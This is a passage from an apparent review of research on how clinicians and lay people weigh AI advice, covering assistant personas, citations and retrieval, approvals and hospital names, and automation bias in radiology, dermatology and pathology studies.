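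Warmth seems to matter less. Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, used GPT-4 to build two agents with the same hidden role, an emergency physician. One was analytical and the other sympathetic. The 49 lay participants rated how urgently a patient needed care on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of the agents, and then rated the case again. The researchers calculated the weight of the agent's advice:

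$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final rating}-\text{first rating}|}{|\text{AI's advice}-\text{first rating}|}$$

Someone who starts at 30, gets advice equivalent to 80 and finishes at 60 has given the advice a weight of 30/50, or 0.6. The formula ignores direction, so it also counts a move away from the advice as influence, though that was presumably rare. The average weight was 0.62 for the analytical agent and 0.63 for the sympathetic one (p = 0.803). Trust ratings did not differ significantly either.

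The comparison was weak because participants did not rate the sympathetic agent as significantly warmer. The more useful finding is that participants shifted their answers considerably towards either agent's advice, even though the agents chose the right level of urgency only 50 to 55% of the time. Following the advice was still sensible on average, because participants were right 35% of the time on their own and 47% after receiving it. Participants who were more confident at first gave the advice less weight, with each extra point on a five-point confidence scale reducing that weight by 0.18.

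Degachi and colleagues asked whether an AI's manner affects how people check its answers. Their 57 lay participants read a conversation about coffee and heart health with either a scientific or a friendly AI. One of the AI's three answers contained an error, and each answer linked to two pages with the correct information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small payment for each one they got right.

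Participants went to the source pages more often with the friendly persona (p = 0.007), but lay people with low health literacy did so more often with the scientific persona, possibly because they found it hard to follow. Persona made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the AI, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted the AI.

The result on checking is fragile. Two thirds of participants clicked no links, while four opened source pages more than 20 times each. The model estimated 18 coefficients from 57 people and assumed that the variance of the counts was about equal to their mean, but the mean was 3.6 visits and the variance about 58. Under those conditions, a few people who click often can easily produce a small p-value. Whether a less authoritative manner encourages checking is worth testing again, with more people and a task that makes most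 of them want to check something.

Minor human cues, such as a voice or the word "I", have small and uneven effects on how people rate an AI's answers. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 US adults put 20 set questions to a simulated language model. It replied in text, with or without a computer-generated voice, and opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Adding the voice made people rate the answers as more accurate (p < 0.001). The word "I" had no overall effect, but it made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, and had the opposite effect on answers about careers.

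Neither cue changed how trustworthy people thought the system was overall, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The medication result is the most relevant to a dosing assistant, but it was one of several interactions. The researchers speculate that saying "I" made the system sound like an expert on drugs.

### What might be different for clinicians

A clinician who knows the drug has less reason to rely on the assistant's title. That would fit both the triage study, where confident people were swayed less, and the hospital studies of telephoned orders, where far fewer nurses complied when they knew the drug. But she consults an assistant on unfamiliar questions, and there she may respond more like the unsure lay participants than one would expect from her training.

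A clinician's own rank may also affect trust. Patients see any doctor as an authority, but a senior cardiologist would expect to supervise an AI that presents itself as a junior colleague, and may find one that presents itself as a consultant presumptuous. A newly qualified nurse might respond differently to both. If a title sways junior staff but irritates senior staff, an average across the whole hospital could show no effect, much as Nißen and colleagues found no effect when they averaged across ages.

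Some evidence on the irritation comes from a 2025 experiment by Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, reported in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 292 participants, mostly German medical students but also some experienced physicians, to imagine a hospital AI that predicts sepsis. The descriptions varied in whether the AI explained its results, how deeply its advice was built into the clinical workflow, and whether the physician had to sign off on decisions made with it. Participants rated their trust in the system and how far it threatened their professional identity, meaning their autonomy, status and control over medical knowledge.

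An explanation increased both trust (a coefficient of 0.51) and the sense of threat (0.35). People who trusted the system more felt slightly less threatened (−0.14), so the increase in trust may have reduced the sense of threat by about 0.07 (0.51 × 0.14), which offsets only a fifth of the direct increase. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers could randomise explanations but not trust. Deeper integration into the workflow raised trust by 0.26, and having to sign raised the sense of threat by 0.34.

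None of these systems claimed an identity, so the study doesn't show how clinicians react to a persona. But it makes it plausible that the same feature can raise both trust and resentment. An AI that calls itself a consultant claims expertise that doctors spent years acquiring, but leaves them with the liability. Some might use it less as a result, even if they rated its advice highly. A more modest persona might provoke less resistance, though its advice could be just as wrong.

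In *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*, young adults and health workers in the US tried a chatbot called Vira. They saw its affiliation with Johns Hopkins as a strength and thought its cartoonish appearance needed work. These are opinions about a single design, with no other version for comparison. The "tool to teammate" trial changed doctors' workflow but not the AI's identity, so despite the word "teammate" it did not test an AI that claimed to be one.

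### How to test a title on clinicians

None of the experiments above tested whether clinicians follow the mistakes of an AI that calls itself a colleague, though such a test would not be hard to design.

The study would randomly assign clinicians to one of two versions of an assistant, both openly identified as AI and identical except that one calls itself a clinical pharmacist. Each clinician would answer a series of dosing questions, see the assistant's advice and answer again. The advice would be right four times in five. Each question would come with right advice for some clinicians and wrong advice for others, so that the hard questions wouldn't all be paired with right advice or all with wrong advice.

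The main outcomes would be RAIR (errors corrected) and RSR (right answers kept). The physician in the earlier example had a RAIR of 60%, an RSR of 70% and a final accuracy of 79%. The table shows what would happen if the title moved RAIR and RSR by 10 points each.

| What the title does | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her defer more | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Makes her more suspicious | 50% | 80% | 78% |
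| Helps her tell good advice from bad | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Makes her worse at telling them apart | 50% | 60% | 76% |

The small apparent improvement in the first row arises only because the title makes the clinician easier to persuade and the AI happens to be right more often than she is. With an AI that was right less often than she is, the same title would do harm.

The same experiment could also vary tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is a good model because it randomly assigns a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not the answer contains an error. It changes only words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", and checks that the edits don't also change features such as length. Varying tone and title independently would show whether "As your clinical pharmacist" affects trust beyond the effect of a confident tone.

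Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers should ask participants afterwards whether they thought a human pharmacist had written or checked the answers, since a title could raise trust by creating that false belief. They should also let some clinicians see the advice without answering first. Comparing the two groups' error rates on the questions with wrong advice would show whether answering first had made clinicians unusually careful.

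The wrong answers determine how many clinicians the study needs. To detect a fall in RSR from 70% to 60%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group must supply about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4]}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

decisions in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong. In the earlier example that happened on 10 questions in every 100, so a clinician who answers 30 questions supplies only three. Decisions by the same person also resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the requirement rises by 40% to about 494 decisions, or 165 clinicians in each group. That makes 330 in all, fewer than the 372 physicians in the Danish study of urinary infections. Adding two tones would not double the number, because every clinician would count towards both the comparison of titles and the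 comparison of tones, although detecting a combined effect of the two would take a larger sample.

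## Do citations and trusted names help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

The reply about the blood thinner cited two papers and was presented as coming from a pharmacist. The physician can't verify that it came from a pharmacist in the minute she has, but she could open one of the papers. Doing so will help her only if right answers come with supporting citations more often than wrong ones do, and if she can recognise support when she reads it.

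### How an assistant comes to cite a source

Assistants that cite real documents commonly search a library before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. CORA, the dermatology assistant Chanda and colleagues built for the study mentioned earlier, works this way. The researchers split 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook into short passages. Software then turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects got similar numbers.

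A language model plans the search for each question, and the software finds the 50 passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's. If the model judges that these passages don't contain enough information for an answer, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another program picks the ten most relevant passages for a second language model, which writes the answer and lists the passages it used.

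A dosing assistant built like this could produce a misleading citation at any of these steps. Its library might hold only an outdated guideline. The search might return a passage about the right drug but for patients with healthy kidneys, because two texts can have similar numbers just by sharing a subject. Cutting up the guideline might separate a dose from the footnote that limits it. The second model might misread the passage, or take the dose from its training data and cite a passage that only mentions the drug. CORA instructed the model to use only the passages it received, but models don't always follow instructions.

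Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), software sent ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and attached the top results as citations. If the answer is wrong, a search for similar pages may well find ones that repeat the mistake. The reader can then learn from the citation that someone else has written something similar, but not where the answer came from.

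*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) presents a method for making citations more accurate, but cautions that a correctly cited passage can itself be wrong or mislead a reader who lacks its context.

### How often medical citations hold up

Chanda and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, which found that language models often give medical references that don't support their claims and sometimes give ones that contradict them.

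*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl et al., 2026) reports similar problems from a study in which 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot on ten cancer cases. UroBot, a urology chatbot built by the same team, shows previews of its source text beside its answers. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were non-existent or outdated, and 83% didn't point to a specific section. UroBot's citations matched the guidelines down to the subsection and page. The urologists trusted UroBot more, but it also gave correct recommendations more often (73% against 50%), so its citations may not explain the difference in trust.

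CORA's citations all came from reputable guidelines or the textbook, but the physicians who read them judged that only 60.6% of the cited passages supported the answer. They judged that at least one passage supported the answer for 80.2% of the questions.

### Dermatology physicians who had to read the sources

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and they got no feedback.

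The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their overall RAIR was 64.3% and their RSR was 64.6%, but both rates depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
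|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no passage did. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians often failed to distinguish a passage about the right disease or drug from one that established the answer.

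The same counts show how much a physician's judgement of support was worth as evidence. Taking only the 219 cases in which either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, its likelihood ratio was

$$\frac{P(\text{judged supportive}\mid\text{CORA right})}{P(\text{judged supportive}\mid\text{CORA wrong})}=\frac{121/171}{23/48}\approx 1.5$$

That is half the ratio of 3 in the earlier hypothetical example of a single audit. CORA was right in 78% of these cases, including 84% of those where the physician saw support and 67% of those where the physician saw none. The physicians' behaviour differed far more between the two groups, as they switched from their first answer to CORA's right one, or abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong, in 75% of cases with apparent support and 25% of those without. Apparent support also left them little able to tell right advice from wrong, since they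 accepted right advice 77% of the time and gave way to wrong advice 65% of the time.

The paper emphasizes the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice that looked well supported. But physicians also rejected right advice in 33 cases, apparently because no passage seemed to support it. Judged by accuracy alone, rejecting right advice was the bigger problem. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so a physician who always followed its advice would have scored about five percentage points higher than the average physician in the study. The physicians had no way of knowing this, and the selection of questions favored CORA. Its search found enough evidence for 45.5% of the questions in a larger set, and the researchers chose only from those.

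Subtracting the published counts gives two further results. Physicians gave up 23 right answers, 17 of them in cases where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA had also given the right answer, but the physician switched to a wrong one anyway, perhaps because the passages were confusing. In another 44 decisions, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and none of the final answers were right. RAIR and RSR exclude both the six cases and the 44.

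### What the dermatology study leaves open

Chanda and colleagues measured whether physicians thought a passage was supportive, but did not assign supportive passages at random. A physician who was already unsure of her own answer might find CORA's answer convincing, rate its source generously and then switch to that answer. Her doubt would explain both the rating and the switch, and the passage might have had little influence on either.

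The groups with wrong advice are also small. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53% for the RSR of 34.8%, and from 79% to 100% for the RSR of 92.0%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

Every physician saw citations, so the study can't separate the effect of the citations from that of CORA's answer. Physicians might also have corrected some of their errors on a second look, without CORA's help. This probably explains little of the improvement, because no physician corrected a wrong initial answer in the 44 cases where CORA was also wrong, although those questions may have been harder.

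The researchers' claim that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer seems too strong. An old textbook may clearly recommend a treatment that newer guidelines no longer recommend, and the official answers to exam questions are sometimes wrong. In such cases, a physician might read the source correctly and still reach an answer that the study marked wrong.

In one respect, the study probably made physicians more careful than usual. They had to rate each passage before continuing, and the relevant sentences were highlighted for them. The physician with the dosing question may not open either paper. The study therefore tested, under fairly favorable conditions, whether doctors will catch an AI's errors if they check its sources.

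The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge only the text. The results therefore concern citations as evidence and don't measure the effect of a journal's or guideline's prestige.

### Citations that people don't check

Ding and colleagues studied 303 lay people, who asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations found by searching for the answer they had just received, while others saw links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions, so someone who asked about the moon might get a link about cooking.

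Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so whether there were any citations seems to have mattered more than how many there were.

Later papers, including Chanda and colleagues', cite this experiment as showing that even random citations raise trust. The paper's abstract makes that claim, but its regression supports it only weakly. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points over none. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so a net gain that small could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

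Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, was enough to count as a check. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, possibly because they checked answers they already doubted. Those who checked a random citation did not trust later answers significantly less.

These findings concern trust ratings, and the researchers didn't measure whether the answers were right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 lay people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources.

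Explanations made participants easier to persuade, as they were more likely to rely on Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped participants tell good advice from bad. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. These contradictions arose naturally, and the researchers kept them.

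This result could be consistent with the dermatology result, although the two look opposite, because the studies compared different things. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources, while Chanda and colleagues compared sources that looked supportive with sources that didn't. Sources could reduce over-reliance overall and still cause it when a misleading passage looks convincing.

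How much of each source people could read may also have mattered. Someone who follows a link from a wrong answer reaches a whole web page, which may contain the right answer, whereas CORA's physicians saw only passages that the system had selected. If this explanation is right, clinicians would have a reason to open the full paper, where they might find, for example, that the trial excluded patients with kidney failure. The explanation is a guess, because neither study compared full documents with excerpts.

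Kim and colleagues also found that people given sources or explanations were more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are one of the few ways to find gaps in an assistant's evidence, so a clinician who stops asking them because she sees a reference could miss an error.

### Showing the search as well as the source

Some assistants now also show how they reached an answer. An agentic assistant decides when to use tools such as a literature search or a dosing calculator, and it can display each step. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing these steps increases physicians' trust. They compared OpenAI's o3 model with its tools, the same model without them, and the older GPT-4o.

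Three US physicians reviewed 315 written cases with images, without knowing which model had produced which output. They preferred the reasoning of the model with tools in 265 cases (84.1%), and in 119 of these the main reason was that it had searched for and cited literature or guidelines. They rejected its reasoning in the other 50 cases, including 15 where the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. So the physicians noticed some misused sources, at least when their only task was to judge the reasoning.

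The physicians also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first. This happened with 23.9% of the tool-using model's wrong answers (49 of 205) and 27.4% of those from the same model without tools (67 of 245), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Neither figure measures reliance in the sense used here, because the physicians made no decisions of their own. They also had to put one answer first even when all three were wrong. Ranking the answers at random would have put a third of each model's wrong answers first, so both figures are better than chance.

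The paper reports a significant advantage for the tool-using model only when it includes a second kind of error, in which a physician did not rank a right answer first. This happened with 5 of the tool-using model's 110 right answers and 37 of the other version's 70. Much of this difference may come from the ranking method. When both versions were right, only one could come first, and the method counted the other as misplaced distrust. The tool-using model was also right more often (34.9% of cases against 22.2%), so physicians may have preferred its answers for their quality rather than because they could see how it reached them.

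Another approach breaks a recommendation into separate claims and links each one to a passage in a guideline. In a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, summarised by OpenTrain AI, the approach raised the share who expressed trust in an AI's treatment recommendations from 26.9% to 66.5%. More conventional ways of explaining the AI had smaller effects. But we can't tell from trust ratings alone whether trust rose only for correct recommendations.

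### Approvals and hospital names

Clinicians usually see a name, such as a journal, hospital or regulator, before they read a cited passage. Most research on such names has studied lay people. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two possible visits six times. The visits varied randomly in six features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit.

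| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
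| AI trained on representative US data | No information | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but this depends partly on their starting point, an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few people would want. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added only 5.7 points, about half as much as a certificate from the Mayo Clinic. If the effects add up, which the survey didn't test, people would prefer a certified AI as good as a general practitioner to an uncertified one as good as a specialist.

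Respondents might have good reasons for that, since an approval could reassure them about safety or about oversight after the AI goes into use, as well as about accuracy. But the survey included the Mayo Clinic as a stand-in for a national testing laboratory because it is a respected name in medicine. Some of its effect may come from the name rather than from any testing people associated with it.

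The local hospital's certificate had the smallest effect, although local validation can detect problems that a national test would miss. Respondents may have doubted that their local hospital could test an AI properly, and many hospitals lack the resources to do so.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, another survey experiment with lay people, regulatory approval multiplied the odds that people would intend to use an AI device by 1.73. High rather than low stated performance multiplied them by 1.59. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so approval may have been no more persuasive than high stated performance.

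A performance figure can itself win trust, much as a seal of approval does. In interviews for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, six lay participants said that the accuracy stated for a fictional device was high enough to earn their trust. Four wanted to know what the device's errors would mean for a patient. That is closer to what a physician would need to ask about a blood thinner.

Some evidence suggests that physicians also respond to information about testing without absorbing it. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians reviewed invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated trial and predictions from an AI model. They rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe how the developers had validated it. Those physicians could hardly have judged whether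 the validation applied to the patient in question. The system was not conversational and claimed no identity, so the finding concerns only how physicians interpret evidence of accuracy.

A physician choosing a conversational assistant may have no FDA decision to go by, because an assistant that meets the exemption conditions described earlier needs no FDA review as a device. She is more likely to see the names of publishers.

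### Journal partnerships and "verified" content

OpenEvidence's agreement with the JAMA Network could improve its answers by letting it search full articles, which can include details that the abstract leaves out, such as the level of kidney function at which a trial's investigators reduced the dose. But the model must still choose the right passage, interpret it correctly and cite it for the right claim.

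Good sources probably improve an assistant's answers, but they don't guarantee a right one. The dermatology study gave CORA a library of specialist guidelines and a standard textbook, and used only questions for which its search had found enough material. Its answer was still wrong in about one decision in eight.

"Verified" is even less specific. A developer could use it to mean that an assistant uses only peer-reviewed articles, that software has matched each sentence to a passage, or that a clinician has read the answer. The last would help the physician with the dosing question most. To make the claim useful, the developer would have to specify who checked what and how often the checks found an error.

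No experiment described here tested whether a journal's name makes clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them, and including some answers with no citation. Researchers could add the journal's name to half of the passages. If physicians gave up more right answers when they saw the name, that would suggest the name makes misleading passages more dangerous.

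An independent trial of a whole product could help a hospital choose between products, but it would not show how much the journals contribute. For example, iatroX's *OpenEvidence's PRECISE Trial* describes a randomised trial that tests whether OpenEvidence can reason better than GPT-4, and the two systems differ in other ways besides the journals.

iatroX, which has a clinical assistant of its own, advises doctors to check every citation and to treat an AI's output as a "consultant's suggestion". In Britain, where iatroX is aiming at doctors in the National Health Service, a consultant is a senior specialist. A junior doctor who took the comparison seriously might be more reluctant to overrule the assistant, even after reading a citation that didn't support its advice.

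## When do clinicians rely on an AI more than its accuracy warrants?

Junior staff also deferred most in an experiment where an AI built up a good record before it began to make mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

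| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

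According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, so the table can't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. If inexperienced readers would have scored 80% alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by 60 points. If they would have scored 50%, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 30 points and the right ones raised it by 30.

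The study also cannot show how much the AI's perfect score on the first ten cases contributed, because every radiologist saw it. But that score would have misled even a careful person. The AI was right on 70% of the 40 later mammograms, and a system with that accuracy gets its first ten answers right only about 3% of the time. Someone who knew only that a system had scored ten out of ten could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92% (by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record). A radiologist's trust could therefore have been consistent with everything she had seen and still been too high. A hospital that tries out an assistant on ten questions could overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

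A clinician can also follow too much wrong advice and still rely on the AI too little overall. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the later mammograms. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have scored about 62%, because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the correct ones.

In another small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they read alone, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions. Each group apparently had only three readers, so one person who was unusually hard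 or easy to sway could have changed the result.

Clinicians can also rely too much on an AI when it misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at those cases less closely.

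### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a wrong answer and argue for it. Sánchez's review includes a 2025 randomised trial in which a language model's erroneous advice misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites what is probably the same trial and describes the model only as "state-of-the-art". Because the trial studied trained physicians, it can't show whether the training helped. A physician who has learned that language models make mistakes still has to work out which answers are wrong. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large the effects are.

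Persuasive wrong answers seem to mislead lay people more than physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions. A language model explained the tool's reasoning in plain language. These explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, the explanations would help lay people on average only when the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

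Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person treats it as part of the evidence. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, particularly if the answer came with an explanation. The physician with the dosing question probably sees the AI's answer first.

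The format of an explanation can matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

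| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures are ranges because they vary with whether the explanation was also right. "Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, so it includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone.

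Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice GPT-4's errors. That is plausible when it is compared with the list, but GPT-4's first choice was wrong on seven cases with the list and only four with step-by-step reasoning. The cases with errors therefore differed between the two formats, and some of the list's errors may have been near misses, which are harder to reject. In the paper's example, a patient had an eye melanoma that had spread, and the list put metastatic carcinoma first.

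The conclusion looks doubtful when the reasoning format is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often in both formats, and those who saw the reasoning had more accurate advice. They still did better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy (p = 0.016), but not in an analysis restricted to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 94% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 91% if it didn't. They may have judged the diagnosis from their own knowledge and paid little attention to the reasoning.

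GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. So even the group with the largest gain would have done better by always accepting its advice.

### Sixty patients and a useless classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who over-rely on an AI at first correct themselves once they see the results. It reports two online experiments, in which participants confirmed that they worked as doctors. In the first, 105 physicians saw 60 patients with an invented disease. An invented AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

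The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. But physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without treatment.

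The physicians' own treatment decisions helped make the AI look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the classification worked. She had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to discover that it didn't.

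In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Overall recoveries were therefore equally common in both groups and no longer supported the classification. Physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

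The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps physicians judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated ones. Physicians could make that error just as easily without an AI, but here the AI made it worse by giving them a reason to leave few "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

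Some of their belief in the classification was reasonable. A physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other, and with groups that small, the two recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points through chance alone. If she assumed that someone had validated the AI, this evidence shouldn't have changed her mind completely. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether the AI had been tested. In the second experiment, the belief that the drug worked is harder to defend, because the evidence across all 60 patients was strong enough to rule out even a moderately effective drug.

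Neither experiment included a comparison in which the classification was attributed to a human. An earlier version with lay people, which didn't present the classification as AI-based, gave similar results, so physicians may be slow to abandon any official-looking category, whether or not it comes from an AI. Physicians who rated the classification as more reliable did not follow it significantly more closely.

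### Clinicians who ignored good advice

The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' 2025 study relied on the AI less than its accuracy warranted. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 sets of skin images (79%), while the dermatologists on their own were right on about 64%. Always following the AI would have raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points, but they gained only one. The researchers had told them at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. Perhaps they thought they were more accurate than that, since nobody told them how they were doing until the end.

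The participants corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers when the AI was right (their RAIR), but gave up 14.4% of their right answers when it was wrong (an RSR of 85.6%). Judged by these rates, they weren't telling good advice from bad. Their high RSR doesn't show that they were good at spotting the AI's mistakes, because they rejected most of the advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong.

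The scoring makes that comparison a little unfair. Dermatologists answered by moving a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", and any answer near the middle counted as wrong. Wrong advice that only made a dermatologist unsure could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, while right advice that only made a dermatologist unsure did not improve the score. Küper and colleagues also measured how far the slider moved and found that dermatologists shifted slightly more towards right advice than wrong advice.

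At first glance, pathologists seem to have been about as resistant. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from an AI that detects cells. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, 25% being the minimum needed for a common DNA test. In about 7% of the assessments made with AI, the AI was wrong and so was the expert, who had been right without it.

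That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Because the AI was often right, the share of its wrong predictions that misled the pathologists must have been higher than 7%. As a share of all decisions, harmful reversals made up 1.5% for the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study (82 of 5,352) and 2.3% in Chanda and colleagues' study of citations (17 of 736). The pathologists therefore had the highest rate of the three, even though 7% looks low next to the mammography results.

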